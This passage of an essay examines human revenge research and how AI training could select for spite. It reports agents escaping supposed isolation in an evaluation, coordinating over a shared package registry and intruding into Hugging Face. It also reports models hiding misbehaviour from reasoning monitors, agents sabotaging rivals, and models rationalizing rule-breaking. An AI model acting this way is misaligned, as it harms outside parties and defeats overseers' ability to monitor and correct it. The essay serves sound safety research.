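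Other measurements from the same experiment fit less well with vengeance. Electrodes on the face picked up slightly more frowning after unfair offers, but frowning didn't predict who would refuse, even in the ultimatum game. Responders classed as prosocial by a separate test refused 46% of unfair ultimatum offers, compared with 27% for individualistic responders, so a concern for fairness seems to have mattered, though Yamagishi's group found no such link in a 2012 study, *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game*. Responders also don't seem to have been furious. Even in the impunity game, their average anger at unfair offers was 1.56 on a scale from 0 to 4, between "a little" and "moderately". Experiments with small sums and anonymous strangers provide only limited evidence about the sort of anger that leads to arson.

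### The reasons people give

When people explain why they punish, they tend to mention deterrence. Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002), in *Why Do We Punish?*, compared what people said with the penalties they chose. Someone who cares about deterrence should set heavier penalties for offences that are hard to detect, while someone who wants wrongdoers to get what they deserve should base the penalty on how bad the act was.

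In the first study by Carlsmith and colleagues, with 336 people, penalties depended strongly on how serious the offence was and hardly at all on how likely it was to be detected or how common it was. In their third study, 351 people strongly preferred deterrence as a theory of punishment, but Carlsmith and colleagues report that their sentencing decisions seemed to be driven exclusively by what the offender deserved. *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (2000), an earlier paper from the same group, reports that people also didn't give longer sentences to offenders who were more likely to reoffend. Carlsmith later ran a similar study with mock jurors and told Science News, in *Why people punish*, that "people don't seem to know why they punish."

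These participants were sentencing strangers for crimes against other people, and they gave up nothing to do it. Still, their disregard for the chance of detection counts against the view that they were secretly calculating how to deter crime. It also counts slightly against the view that selection shaped their sense of desert to deter, since a penalty that ignores the chance of escape will often be too light. Matching the penalty to the wrong may be a rough substitute that worked well enough in small groups, where cheats were easier to find.

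In the Zurich experiment, too, the men said afterwards that they cared more about deterrence than retribution, rating deterrence at 3.06 and retribution at 1.75 on a five-point scale. Those who said they cared about deterrence spent more on open than on secret punishment (a correlation of 0.417), but ratings of retribution had no relation to the amount of secret punishment (0.017). Crockett and colleagues suggest that people may lack insight into their wish for retribution or be reluctant to admit it. The second correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a modest correlation could easily go unnoticed in a small sample. The significance levels printed with both correlations imply a sample of about 46 men, perhaps those who punished at all.

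In a 2019 review of research on revenge, Joshua Conrad Jackson, Virginia Choi and Michele Gelfand rank deterrence among the weaker immediate motives. The experiments with secret punishment and sentencing also suggest that deterrence is a weak motive. If people overstate their interest in deterrence when asked, it may be weaker still. But the ranking covers only what people want when they take revenge, so it doesn't explain why revenge spread.

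### Retaliation that follows the punisher's interests

People retaliate more when they have something to gain from it. In *The Effect of Impression Formation on Rejection in the Ultimatum Game*, Tham, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2021) had 199 people in Japan play ten rounds against a computer program they believed was human. The program offered them 200 coins out of 1,000 in most or all rounds. In half of the conditions, participants were told that the proposer would decide afresh each round, so refusing might improve later offers. In the other half, they were told that the proposer had fixed all ten offers in advance.

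In Tham and colleagues' statistical model, a typical participant's odds of refusing an unfair offer were about even when refusal couldn't change anything and about ten to one when it could. The prospect of better offers made a large difference, but many people refused without it. Refusing cost little, since coins counted only towards a 15-yen bonus that some participants received. Tham and colleagues left out the last round because people behaved differently in it, which is unfortunate because a last encounter is where resentment and strategy should lead to different choices.

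*What Are Punishment and Reputation for?* (Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues, 2012) compared theories that people evolved to punish because it upholds their group's norms with theories that they evolved to punish because it gets them more out of cooperation personally. Wherever the predictions differed, participants' behaviour fitted the second kind of theory. A later result from Krasnow's group, described in the review *Punishment: one tool, many uses* (2019), fits it too. People were more willing to pay to punish someone who had mistreated a third party if they thought he would also mistreat them.

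The danger here is to the punisher, whereas in the sentencing studies it was to society, which may explain why the risk of another offence made no difference in those studies. People may be quite sensitive to signs that an offender threatens them but rather insensitive to the general benefits of deterrence.

A purely strategic account easily explains these results, but so does the view that people simply get angrier when they are at risk themselves. Tham and colleagues' result is harder to explain by anger alone, because the offers were equally insulting in both conditions and only the usefulness of refusing changed. Participants who could influence later offers also reported a stronger wish to deter, but not a significantly stronger wish to retaliate. At least some of them seem to have refused in order to get better offers.

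### What anger might be for

Some evolutionary psychologists explain anger as a way of getting better treatment. Sell and colleagues (2017) argue in *The grammar of anger* that the typical trigger is a sign that someone gives too little weight to your welfare when making decisions. They call this weight a welfare tradeoff ratio. Suppose your flatmate takes your car for the evening, which is worth 10 to him, knowing that you will miss a job interview worth 50 to you. If he had counted your losses at a quarter of his own, the missed interview would have weighed 12.5 against his gain of 10, and he would have left the car alone. Taking it shows that he counts them at less than a fifth.

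According to the theory, the function of anger is to raise that fraction. To do that, you might argue with him, refuse to lend him things or threaten him. If it turns out that he didn't know about the interview, you lose the evidence of his low regard, and much of your anger should fade. This is close to Strawson's view that resentment responds to ill will, but it adds that anger is a way of bargaining. Sell and colleagues report that people said they were angrier when an offender had targeted them specifically, and that the logic of anger was the same across cultures. They also cite evidence that children blind from birth make normal angry faces, which they can't have learned by watching others.

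In a related account from 2013, Michael McCullough, Robert Kurzban and Benjamin Tabak proposed that humans have an evolved system for revenge, whose function is deterrence, and another for forgiveness, which holds revenge back when the relationship is worth keeping. If they are right, we probably forgive a valuable business partner more readily than a stranger who did us the same wrong, perhaps without noticing why.

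If anger is for bargaining, complaining should sometimes replace punishment. Xiao and Houser (2005), in *Emotion expression in human punishment behavior*, found that responders in ultimatum games were more likely to refuse offers when they couldn't tell proposers how they felt. A calculating punisher would also prefer a message, as a cheaper deterrent. But bargaining can't be the whole explanation. Tham and colleagues mention a 2017 experiment by Samahita in which people accepted unfair offers slightly more often when they could express their feelings to the experimenter. The proposer never heard the complaint, so it couldn't have made him behave better, but people seem to have found it a relief just to tell somebody.

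People sometimes punish in secret, although this cannot make the offender treat anyone better. If the theories are right about what anger is for, angry people must often be unaware of its purpose. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) compares other emotions to disgust, which protected people from infection long before anyone knew about microbes. People still feel disgusted by a dead cockroach they know is sterile. Secretly punishing a stranger could be a similar misfire, of anger that developed when offenders usually found out who had punished them. *Does suffering suffice?* (2020), an experimental paper on retribution, suggests that people may punish in secret out of a habitual concern for their reputation, which persists even when nothing is at stake.

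This explanation differs from the commitment theory, in which a temper works partly because it ignores secrecy. It is hard to tell the two apart from secret punishment alone. If secret punishment is a misfire, people might gradually stop as they get stronger assurances of privacy and more experience of it. The drop in refusals in the Hefei cubicle shows that privacy matters, but those refusals harmed nobody, and the students went in only once.

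*Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* (2022) summarises earlier experiments in which people who were punished seldom became more cooperative towards their punisher. This is a problem for theories in which revenge benefits the avenger by reforming the offender. It is less of a problem for the commitment theory, in which most of the benefit comes from deterring wrongs before anyone attempts them. Experiments that begin after a wrong has been committed can't measure that benefit.

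### Angry faces

If anger commits people to retaliating, showing it should make their threats more believable. Reed, DeScioli and Pinker tested this online in *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* (2014), using an ultimatum game for one dollar. Before making an offer, the proposer saw a written demand for either half the money or 70% of it, along with a short film of the responder's face. The responder was really an actress, who looked either angry or neutral.

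People often refuse offers of less than half, so the demand for half was believable without an angry face, and adding one didn't change what proposers offered. The demand for 70% was less believable, because a responder who stuck to it would have to turn down an even split and get nothing. Proposers facing this demand offered more on average when the responder looked angry. Reed and DeScioli point out that if the face had simply frightened people or made them feel sorry for the responder, it should have raised offers in both cases.

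Reed and his co-authors conclude that angry faces are honest signals. Proposers in the experiment did treat the face as a signal, but an actress was posing it and her demand was scripted. In a press release from the Association for Psychological Science, *Angry Faces Back Up Verbal Threats, Making Them Seem More Credible*, Reed says the researchers were surprised that a faked expression worked. Mimics unwilling to retaliate could therefore benefit from an angry face, which is the Viceroy problem again. Proposers also offered more when told that the angry face belonged to a "typical responder" rather than their own partner. Perhaps they took it as a hint about responders in general, but they couldn't learn from it whether their own partner was angrier than most. Part of the effect may therefore have nothing to do with reading a partner's commitment.

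Real faces carry some information. In *Predictably angry* (2018), van Leeuwen and colleagues found that observers judging from photographs did 10% better than random guessing, and that responders who were angry about a low offer were more likely to refuse it. A proposer who relied on so small an advantage would often offer more than a responder required, or provoke a refusal by offering too little.

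Reed and DeScioli describe another experiment, in which players who smiled more before a cooperation game cooperated more, whether or not the smile looked genuine. Their partners weren't clearly more likely to cooperate in return, so they made little use of a fairly reliable signal. Proposers facing the actress did nearly the opposite by relying on a false signal.

Bob's written threat in Dufwenberg and colleagues' game didn't need a facial expression to back it up, because sending it raised his own expectations. The actress's demand for 70% can't have worked that way, since she had no expectations to disappoint. It worked to the extent that proposers thought they were facing someone who would rather lose the money than back down.

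## How training could select for spite in AI systems

Training shapes an AI system through a score, much as evolution shaped human tempers through their effects on survival and reproduction. The system attempts a task, and software scores the attempt and adjusts the system's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is the system's material payoff, but the system may come to want something else, just as the avenger wanted to hurt a cheat rather than increase her own fitness.

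Macé and colleagues describe four routes by which training could produce spite. Spite could act as a commitment device that makes other agents give way. Hurting a rival could directly raise a system's score when agents compete. A system could copy spite from people. It could also become spiteful when something it learned for another reason generalizes badly. Each route works only under certain conditions, and knowing them could help developers decide what to change.

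### Making other agents give way

A vengeful temper raises a system's score as a commitment device only if other agents in training learn about it and adapt. In many evolutionary models, agents can see each other's preferences directly, but an AI agent usually has to infer its partner's preferences from the partner's behavior.

Training can select for spite in at least one simple setting. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each encounter lasted 100 rounds. Half the time an agent faced another learning agent, and otherwise it faced a simple opponent with a random strategy. It wasn't told which. The agents learned to assess a partner and adjust to it within the encounter.

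The agents' readiness to adapt made them exploitable. When the researchers froze one of these agents and trained a newcomer against it, the newcomer learned to extort it, pushing it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two extortionists trained against each other, both became more cooperative. If the researchers instead told agents what kind of opponent they faced, the agents had no need to learn to adapt and ended up defecting. They knew when an opponent was another learning agent, but not how it would respond to being cheated.

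A temper also has to last long enough for others to respond to it. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) compared selfish learners with learners that tried to raise the pair's total payoff, or to narrow the gap when one player was doing much better. In a game where cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 2, only about 6% of selfish pairs settled on mutual cooperation. Most pairs did when one player used the other rule. When the learning rules could evolve, selfish learning won if the rules changed about as fast as the players' strategies, but became unstable in many games if the rules changed more slowly.

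A vengeful temper presumably faces the same difficulty, since training could change it before anyone had learned to fear it. In Weis and colleagues' experiment, agents adapted within an encounter, while their weights changed only between encounters. Language models can also adapt to what they read without any change in their weights, so they may meet this condition too. But the rule that spread in McAvoy and colleagues' simulations isn't spiteful, because although it may lower a richer partner's payoff, it does so to narrow the gap and not to make the partner suffer. Selection for commitment can therefore favour fairness instead of revenge, depending on the game.

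A more basic objection is that a system can retaliate without wanting to. Each simple opponent in Weis and colleagues' experiment consisted of five numbers: its chances of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Setting the chance of cooperating after a betrayal to zero is enough to make an opponent retaliate, and nobody would say that it bears a grudge. Even the extortionists only had to learn which moves led to more reward.

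If a language model has to haggle over prices, play party games and share a computing budget with other agents, a spiteful preference might still be simpler than a separate habit for each, as DiGiovanni and colleagues argued. But a capable model could also handle them all by working out each time whether retaliation would improve its partner's behaviour, or by following a general policy of punishing cheats. It isn't clear which of these training would produce first.

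Pretraining on human writing could help vengefulness emerge. In Friedman and Singh's model, avengers are at a disadvantage while their vengefulness is mild. A language model has already learned what fierce retaliation looks like before it meets another agent in training, so it may be able to skip that stage.

To make training less likely to select for spite in this way, Macé and colleagues suggest leaving out games like Chicken, in which one side's toughness makes the other back down. Developers could also change each agent's partners often or hide agents' histories, so that no agent could benefit from its reputation. That would also remove some of the reasons to cooperate. Agents that nobody fears might get worse deals too, though Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small.

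### When a rival's loss counts as a gain

Spite can also raise an agent's score even if nobody learns about it. Suppose several agents take a test, and one of them can sabotage a rival. If it does, it loses 1 point and the rival loses 3. Sabotage lowers the saboteur's reward if the developer rewards each agent for its own points. If the developer instead rewards each agent for its score relative to the others' scores, whether sabotage helps depends on how many agents there are.

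| Agents in all | Saboteur's own score | Average score of the others | Saboteur's score relative to that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| 3 | −1 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | −1 | −0.75 | −0.25 |

If training selects agents by how their scores compare with the average, an agent can benefit from sabotaging a rival even when this lowers its own score. Sabotage helps if the rival's loss is greater than the saboteur's loss multiplied by the number of other agents. For example, if the rival loses three times as much as the saboteur, sabotage helps when there are fewer than four agents in total. With more than four, it lowers the average too little to make up for the saboteur's own loss.

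Huck and Oechssler (1998) found the same rule for human revenge in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*. In their model, players divide 2 units, and a proposer offers either half or a very small amount. If the small amount is 0.1, a responder who refuses it loses 0.1 and the proposer loses 1.9, which is 19 times as much. Vengeful responders therefore do better than calm ones in any population of fewer than 20. The players know how many of each type there are but not who is which, so this qualifies the result that selection removes preferences nobody can observe. In a small population, an avenger can get ahead just by making its competitors poorer. Huck and Oechssler also show that revenge can survive in a population of any size if people interact in small groups.

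If the developer keeps only the top scorer, even a large number of agents may not protect against sabotage. Suppose the saboteur has 10 points, the leader has 11, and none of the other 98 agents has more than 8. If the sabotage takes one point from the saboteur and three from the leader, the saboteur wins with 9. Macé and colleagues give selection of the highest scorer as their main example of this route. They also suggest that training could produce spite towards outsiders if it selected whole groups by how well they did against other groups.

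The saboteur could do all of this just because it wants to win and its rival is in the way, without wanting the rival to fail. Researchers could test this by offering it a way to hurt a rival that has already lost. An agent that wanted only to win would have no reason to use it. Macé and colleagues say they would worry less if networks turned out not to form motives about other agents' preferences, even after long training in games that mix conflict and cooperation.

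Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) write in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that it is still largely an open question whether rewarding relative performance makes agents more prone to conflict. They suggest that competition could select for traits such as vengefulness and aggression, and cite several theoretical models. One of these, in Ely and Szentes's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), shows selection for self-replication rather than spite. In its economy, AI-run machines produce both consumer goods and new machines that run the same software. Software that puts slightly more of its output into new machines makes more copies of itself. If buyers know exactly what software each machine runs, they pay less for these machines, which then die out. If buyers have only imperfect signals, however good, the only stable outcome is one in which machines produce nothing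 but more machines.

In Ely and Szentes's model, self-promotion spreads because a tiny distortion is almost impossible for buyers to detect, so the market penalty for it is smaller than the advantage in copying. The machines crowd each other out without attacking or wanting to attack. Transparency would limit this self-promotion, but it makes a vengeful temper more effective as a commitment, because the temper deters only those who know about it.

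The obvious change to training is to reward an agent's own performance. The sabotage in the table would then lose the saboteur 1 point, however many agents there were. Macé and colleagues also suggest giving agents some reward for benefiting others. In a two-agent contest scored by the difference in points, this bonus would have to be large. Sabotage improves the difference by 2 and takes 3 points from the rival, so it would lower the saboteur's reward only if the bonus were more than two thirds of a point for each of the rival's points.

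Macé and colleagues also suggest replacing zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, with tasks that teach the same skills. They make an exception for safety methods that rely on these games, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that people can judge the answer more easily.

### How language models meet other agents in training

In 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that developers were building and testing AI systems in isolation. Researchers were already trying alternatives. *SPIRAL* (2025) has language models play two-player zero-sum games against themselves and reports that this develops reasoning skills that transfer broadly. Training against a fixed opponent worked less well, because in self-play the opponent keeps improving. *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025) applies self-play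 to a model that can already follow instructions, and cites earlier work on negotiation and on Werewolf, a party game of hidden identities. *GameSmith* (2026) scales up zero-sum self-play with synthesised games.

These games reward winning at another player's expense, but they don't reward taking a loss to hurt someone. If one side's gain always equals the other's loss, no move can take 1 point from the player who makes it and 3 from the opponent. A model trained on them may never learn the difference between wanting to win and wanting the opponent to lose, because the two always lead to the same moves. *SPIRAL* also adjusts rewards for how well each player can expect to do, but this doesn't add a reason to harm the opponent beyond the one already in the game.

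Developers also compare agents' scores outside games. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, a method for training language models, a model makes several attempts at the same task, and training reinforces what the above-average attempts did. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) used this method on gpt-oss-20b, an openly available model from OpenAI. The method seems to select on relative performance, and the arithmetic in the table still applies if the saboteur's own score counts towards the average. But if the attempts run separately, none can lower another's score, so the comparison gives the model no reason to harm anyone. The model may also have no information about the other attempts.

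That changes if the attempts share something they can damage. Suppose sixteen attempts depend on one file, and one of them copies the file and deletes the original. It can score above average if the deletion lowers each of the other scores by more than it lowers its own. If it harmed only one other attempt, it would have to lower that attempt's score by more than fifteen times as much as its own. Training would then reinforce the deletion, even though all sixteen attempts came from the same model and the model did worse overall.

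Agents can also share resources that their developers believe are separate. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, describe an evaluation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, in which about 1,200 agents each had a supposedly isolated computing environment. The agents found they could all reach the same internal package registry and used it as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They mostly cooperated, and some helped others without benefiting themselves, so the episode isn't evidence of sabotage between rivals. But it shows that attempts can affect each other even when developers meant to keep them apart.

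### Copying people who retaliate

A system can learn spite without encountering another agent. If it is trained to imitate people, and some of them retaliate even when they gain nothing by it, retaliating will bring its behaviour closer to theirs. A system can also learn spite from people's ratings of its answers. If raters prefer answers that advise getting back at a rude neighbour, the system will learn to give that advice.

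People also do harmful things because they are mistaken. Macé and colleagues mention the fixed-pie error, in which negotiators overestimate how much the other side's gain must come at their own expense. A negotiator who makes this error may block something the other side badly wants because she expects to benefit. A system that copied her might learn to block what others want without learning the mistaken belief behind it. Hammond and colleagues add that people tend to judge fairness in their own favour, which could teach a system to see wrongs where there were none.

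Imitating vengeful writing doesn't have to give a model a preference for revenge, though. A language model that can write a convincing letter from a jilted lover has learned how vengeful people write, and it can write a forgiving letter just as well. The model would be vengeful only if it behaved vengefully when acting as itself, including in situations unlike the ones it copied. Human writing also contains plenty of mercy, and we don't know in advance whether a model will copy the mercy or the vengeance.

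Macé and colleagues suggest filtering the data and telling people who provide demonstrations how to behave in situations with several agents. Filtering is difficult because the same act can be revenge or deterrence, and people's explanations are unreliable. In the sentencing experiments, people favoured deterrence in principle but chose penalties that fitted the offence. A model that learned from both people's explanations and their choices might punish out of retribution and explain it as deterrence. Removing every example of punishment would avoid this, but could leave a system unable to respond sensibly to being cheated.

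### Punishments that training never tests

The remaining route Macé and colleagues describe is failure of generalization, where training produces spite it didn't reward or makes a slight tendency much worse. They compare this to disproportionate revenge in humans, which may be a deterrent misfiring outside the conditions that shaped it. Wanting to punish may also be simpler for a network to learn than working out when punishment is useful.

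Their clearest example involves a strategy called grim trigger. An agent using it cooperates until its partner defects once, after which it always defects. If all the agents in training learn to cooperate to avoid this punishment, none of them carries it out, so training has no chance to make it less severe.

Suppose an agent loses 2 points when it carries out a punishment, and 20 when it carries out a version ten times as harsh. If partners slip and trigger the punishment once in every hundred encounters, the harsher version scores 0.18 points lower on average, so training tends to favour the milder one. If partners never slip, the two versions score the same. Training could then produce either, and developers wouldn't find out which until someone cheated the agent after release.

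In Huck and Oechssler's model, once enough responders are vengeful, every proposer offers half. Vengeful responders then have nothing to refuse, so they earn the same as calm ones and nothing selects against them. Friedman and Singh's model avoids this because people make mistakes, so an avenger who overreacts ends up worse off.

Developers could have some partners defect on purpose, so that agents have to carry out their punishments in training. That alone would correct only the harshness that lowers the punisher's own score. If an agent can ruin its partner with almost no loss to itself, its score will be almost the same whether it imposes a mild penalty or ruin, so the developer has to penalize excessive punishment separately. Hammond and colleagues call vengefulness a crude way to sustain cooperation and think punishments carefully calibrated to avoid unnecessary damage would do better.

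Almost any bad disposition could be a failure of generalization, so this explanation doesn't tell us which failures to expect. Macé and colleagues accept that selection pressures alone can't predict them, so they want developers to search for spite directly.

### Two kinds of adversarial training

"Adversarial training" can mean training agents by having them compete against each other, as in *SPIRAL*, and such competition may select for spite. It can also mean searching for inputs that make a system behave badly, then penalizing that behaviour in training, which is one of Macé and colleagues' remedies for spite. For example, a tester might tell a system that another agent has cheated it and can no longer be deterred, offer the system a way to ruin that agent, and penalize it for accepting.

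The penalty might remove the wish to retaliate, or it might teach the system to retaliate only when it thinks nobody is looking, or to give a better reason for retaliating. Brennan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalized models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. When the penalties were strong enough, the models kept misbehaving but hid it. Penalizing only spiteful acts doesn't punish candid reasoning, but it can still favour a system that recognizes tests. Checking a system's reasoning for spite without using the results in training would be safer, because the system would then have no incentive to hide spite in its reasoning.

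### Whether early motives last

All these changes assume that what developers do during training affects what a system ends up wanting. Macé and colleagues consider two possibilities, one of which is that training is highly path-dependent. In that case, a system first picks up rough motives, which at some point develop into a lasting goal. The system then understands its training well enough to protect that goal by scoring well. An early desire to harm rivals could become permanent, so it would matter a great deal whether early training included contests. But developers would have to predict both which motives a given kind of training produces and what goal those motives turn into.

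If training isn't very path-dependent, the order of events has little effect on the result, which depends on what training rewards overall and which solutions are easiest for networks to learn. Removing contests from the early stages would then achieve little if later stages still rewarded the top scorer.

A model by Brennan and colleagues illustrates how the effects of experience might persist. Their agent chooses between finishing a task and obeying a rule of conduct, and it learns by counting which choice its environment has rewarded. Suppose people rewarded the rule in 90 of its first 100 experiences, so it follows the rule about 90% of the time. If it then trains somewhere that rewards only the task, it follows the rule 75% of the time after 20 more experiences and 50% after 80. With ten times as much early experience, the fall to 50% would take 800. If the agent remembered only its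 last 50 experiences, 50 task-only ones would be enough to wipe out the rule. Brennan and colleagues also experimented with small neural networks, which they don't claim behave like language models. They note that an environment can instil bad behaviour as effectively as good behaviour.

Evidence from language models is mixed, and it concerns traits other than spite. Khursheed and colleagues taught gpt-oss-20b five rules, including two that made it prefer certain cheeses and American companies. They then rewarded it for breaking other rules, either by answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems or by cheating on coding tasks. The preference for America often weakened, though the researchers weren't trying to remove it. The earlier training also only delayed the harmful answers. After 60 steps, models taught the rules answered 60% of the rewritten requests harmfully, compared with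 82% for the original model after the same training, but after 120 steps the rates were about the same.

Some of the training survived. Models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks still cheated less than the original model on short written tasks, which were unlike the tasks where cheating had been rewarded. Khursheed and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly during later training for capabilities, and a 2026 experiment in which a small amount of conflicting data erased what earlier alignment training had taught. If spite behaves like these traits, later training is most likely to remove it in situations where that training provokes it. A punishment that no partner ever triggers could survive because it never occurs during training and so is never corrected.

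Khursheed and colleagues' models also broke their rules by reasoning that the rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". Such reasoning appeared in 92% of the harmful answers from models with the rules, compared with 34% of those from the original model. A system that had learned a rule against vengeance might likewise keep the rule but justify its revenge as deterrence if retaliation later raised its score.

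## Retaliation by AI systems: what has been observed

Small neural networks that learn games by trial and error have never processed human writing, so if they punish cheats, they can't have copied this from people. A language model that responds to an insult with another insult may have learned in training that retaliation is rewarded, or it may be imitating what angry people write. Experiments on game-playing agents therefore mainly provide evidence about whether competition selects for retaliation, while the evidence from language models is mainly about what they have learned from human text.

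### Agents that punish when it pays

By the logic of the trust game, agents that care only about their own reward shouldn't punish if punishing lowers it. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) tested something close to this with groups of five learning agents, which played the repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. After each round, agents could punish their own partner in some versions and a player from another game in others. Punishing took 3 points from the target and 10 from the punisher, but an agent that punished a defector got some points back.

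The size of that refund decided the outcome. With a refund of 7, an agent lost 3 points overall each time it punished a defector, and no population learned to punish or to cooperate. With a refund of 12, it gained 2 points, and every population learned to cooperate. Reputation was meant to make up for the loss at the smaller refund, but it wasn't enough. Punishing a defector improved an agent's public reputation, and in some versions agents chose their partners by reputation, so a known punisher might have attracted more partners.

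Agents that gain 2 points for each defector they punish are closer to bounty hunters than to avengers. Dasgupta and Musolesi say the refund could also represent an intrinsic reward, perhaps something like satisfaction at seeing a cheat punished. But the satisfaction of Friedman and Singh's avenger doesn't count towards her material payoff, whereas these agents were trained on the full refund. The experiment shows that a taste for punishing defectors can make a population cooperate, but not how agents could acquire that taste, because the researchers supplied it.

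The agents also punished cooperators. When they could punish only their own partners, this was common for roughly the first 140 of 2,000 episodes, and it discouraged cooperation, which didn't take off until about the 350th. Much of this early punishment, which looks like generalized spite, was probably random exploration, because each agent began by choosing at random almost 90% of the time. It faded as agents learned that punishing a cooperator lost them 10 points and gained them nothing.

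Punishment later became rare because few agents defected. Among agents that punished their own partners and couldn't choose them, this led to small cycles: free-riding gradually returned, and punishment followed. Friedman and Singh's mix of avengers and calm players balances in a similar way, except that their avengers lose by punishing.

### Punishment as a built-in rule

In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) call it unrealistic to assume that punishers profit directly from punishing. They also report that giving standard learning agents the option to punish often fails to produce cooperation. In their method, a rule determines when and how hard each agent punishes, and the agent learns only how to play when everyone follows such a rule. The rule is a commitment device, much like Schelling's idea of handing a threat to someone who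 is sure to carry it out.

One of their games shows why this works. Five players each have 1 unit and can put it into a pool, which triples and is then shared equally. A player who contributes gets back 0.6 of her own unit, so contributing loses her 0.4. Now suppose each of the other four fines her an amount δ if she keeps her unit. Contributing is better for her when

4δ > 0.4, or δ > 0.1.

The amount the other players lose by imposing fines doesn't affect this, because the rule makes them take that loss anyway. In the experiments, the fines had to be somewhat larger. Agents cooperated fully once the fine reached 0.3, even if the punisher lost 1.4 by imposing it. With a fine of 0.2, they cooperated fully only if the punisher lost no more than 0.4. Tang and colleagues attribute this to large losses for punishers making cooperation harder to learn.

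The rule requires a definition of a wrong. Each agent trains a network to identify the actions by another player that would most reduce the agent's own reward, and the rule treats those actions as defections, with heavier fines for worse actions. In a version of the pool game with partial contributions, agents imposed the full fine on players who gave nothing and 79% or 70% of it on players who gave something. That is more proportionate than Friedman and Singh's avenger, who does the same damage after any betrayal. But a definition based on harm to oneself leaves out the ill will that Strawson thought resentment was about. An agent using it would treat a clumsy helper like an enemy if both did the same damage, and might treat a competitor as a defector simply for doing better.

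The rule also makes punishment less likely if a partner's defections haven't fallen. Agents often punished a partner that the researchers had programmed always to defect, but they did so less over time. In this respect they resemble a calculating punisher, since a vengeful agent would have no reason to stop because the offender wasn't learning. This weakens the threat, because a patient partner who understood the rule could accept the early fines and then defect with less punishment.

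When agents of this kind played only each other, the feature that makes them ease off punishment had almost no effect on their scores. Tang and colleagues tested this in the Coin Game, where an agent gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but its partner loses 2 if the coin is the partner's colour. Pairs earned 24.628 on average with the feature and 24.617 without it, because they had learned not to take each other's coins and there was little left to punish. But against the hopeless defector, the version without the feature kept punishing and lost points by doing so. A developer who watched only well-behaved agents playing each other would have missed this difference. Macé and colleagues worry about the same problem, that agents may have learned punishments that training never tests.

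One of the rival methods in the comparison gave agents a bonus for punishing in line with a group norm. In the Coin Game, both agents ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins. The bonus explains their behaviour, and the harm they did each other was a side effect of earning it, although an observer might think they were feuding out of spite.

### Learning whom to trust

An older experiment at OpenAI got agents to respond to cheats without giving them a bonus or a rule for doing so. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, gave agents random loyalties during training. In any episode, an agent might receive part of another agent's reward as its own, and it often had only a rough idea of how much. Because it couldn't be sure who was a friend, it had to judge the others by what they did. Baker then tested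 the agents without these loyalties, so each received only its own reward.

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 0 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player loses 2. Agents trained without random loyalties ended up always defecting, while agents trained with them learned to cooperate with each other and defected more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated.

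Baker describes this as punishing defectors, but the punishment is very mild. Against a partner that always defects, an agent gets 0 by defecting and −2 by cooperating, so it gives up nothing by defecting. This corresponds to opting out in the trust game, not to taking revenge. The cooperation needs more explanation than the defection, because an agent could have got 4 points instead of 2 by defecting against a partner that cooperated whatever happened.

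The agents also learned about partners they had never played. Baker put agents in groups of three, let one watch a newcomer play someone else, and then paired the two for the first time in the last round. Agents were much more likely to defect if the newcomer had always defected than if it had always cooperated. Tracking reputations for longer was harder, and agents did it better when they had sometimes trained against older versions of themselves. Baker suggests that more variety among opponents would help further. This fits the theory, since tracking past behaviour is useful only if partners differ.

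All the loyalties in these experiments were friendly or neutral. In his closing remarks, Baker adds that he had since tried antisocial preferences, which make one agent gain from another's losses, and that reputation then emerged "much more stably". He gives no data, but the result is plausible, because an agent that may meet partners who benefit from hurting it has more reason to remember who did what. Some agents may therefore learn caution from the spite of others. But the same networks play both parts, so each also learns to hurt others whenever its own loyalty is negative. The networks presumably keep that skill when the loyalties are switched off for a test, even though they no longer have a reason to do harm.

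In a simulated world with enough food for only two of three agents, Baker's agents also learned to form pairs that kept the third away from the food. In some cases, a single agent suffered about 90% of the deaths. The pair got more food this way, so the behavior is competition for food and not evidence of spite.

### A story about an old injury

Unlike these agents, a language model might hold a grudge because of a story it was told. Jain and Kumar (2026) tested this in *LUDOBENCH* using Ludo, a race game in which landing on an opponent's piece sends it back to the start. They showed six models each of 40 board positions twice, with the same dice and pieces both times. They told the model once that there had been no earlier conflict, and once that an opponent had captured one of its pieces. Both times, they asked for the best legal move to win.

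| Model | Positions where the story changed the move | Retaliatory captures with the story | The same captures without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 33% | 80% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 20% | 78% | 73% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 6% | 86% | 83% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 5% | 31% | 33% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3% | 88% | 85% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 57% | 57% |

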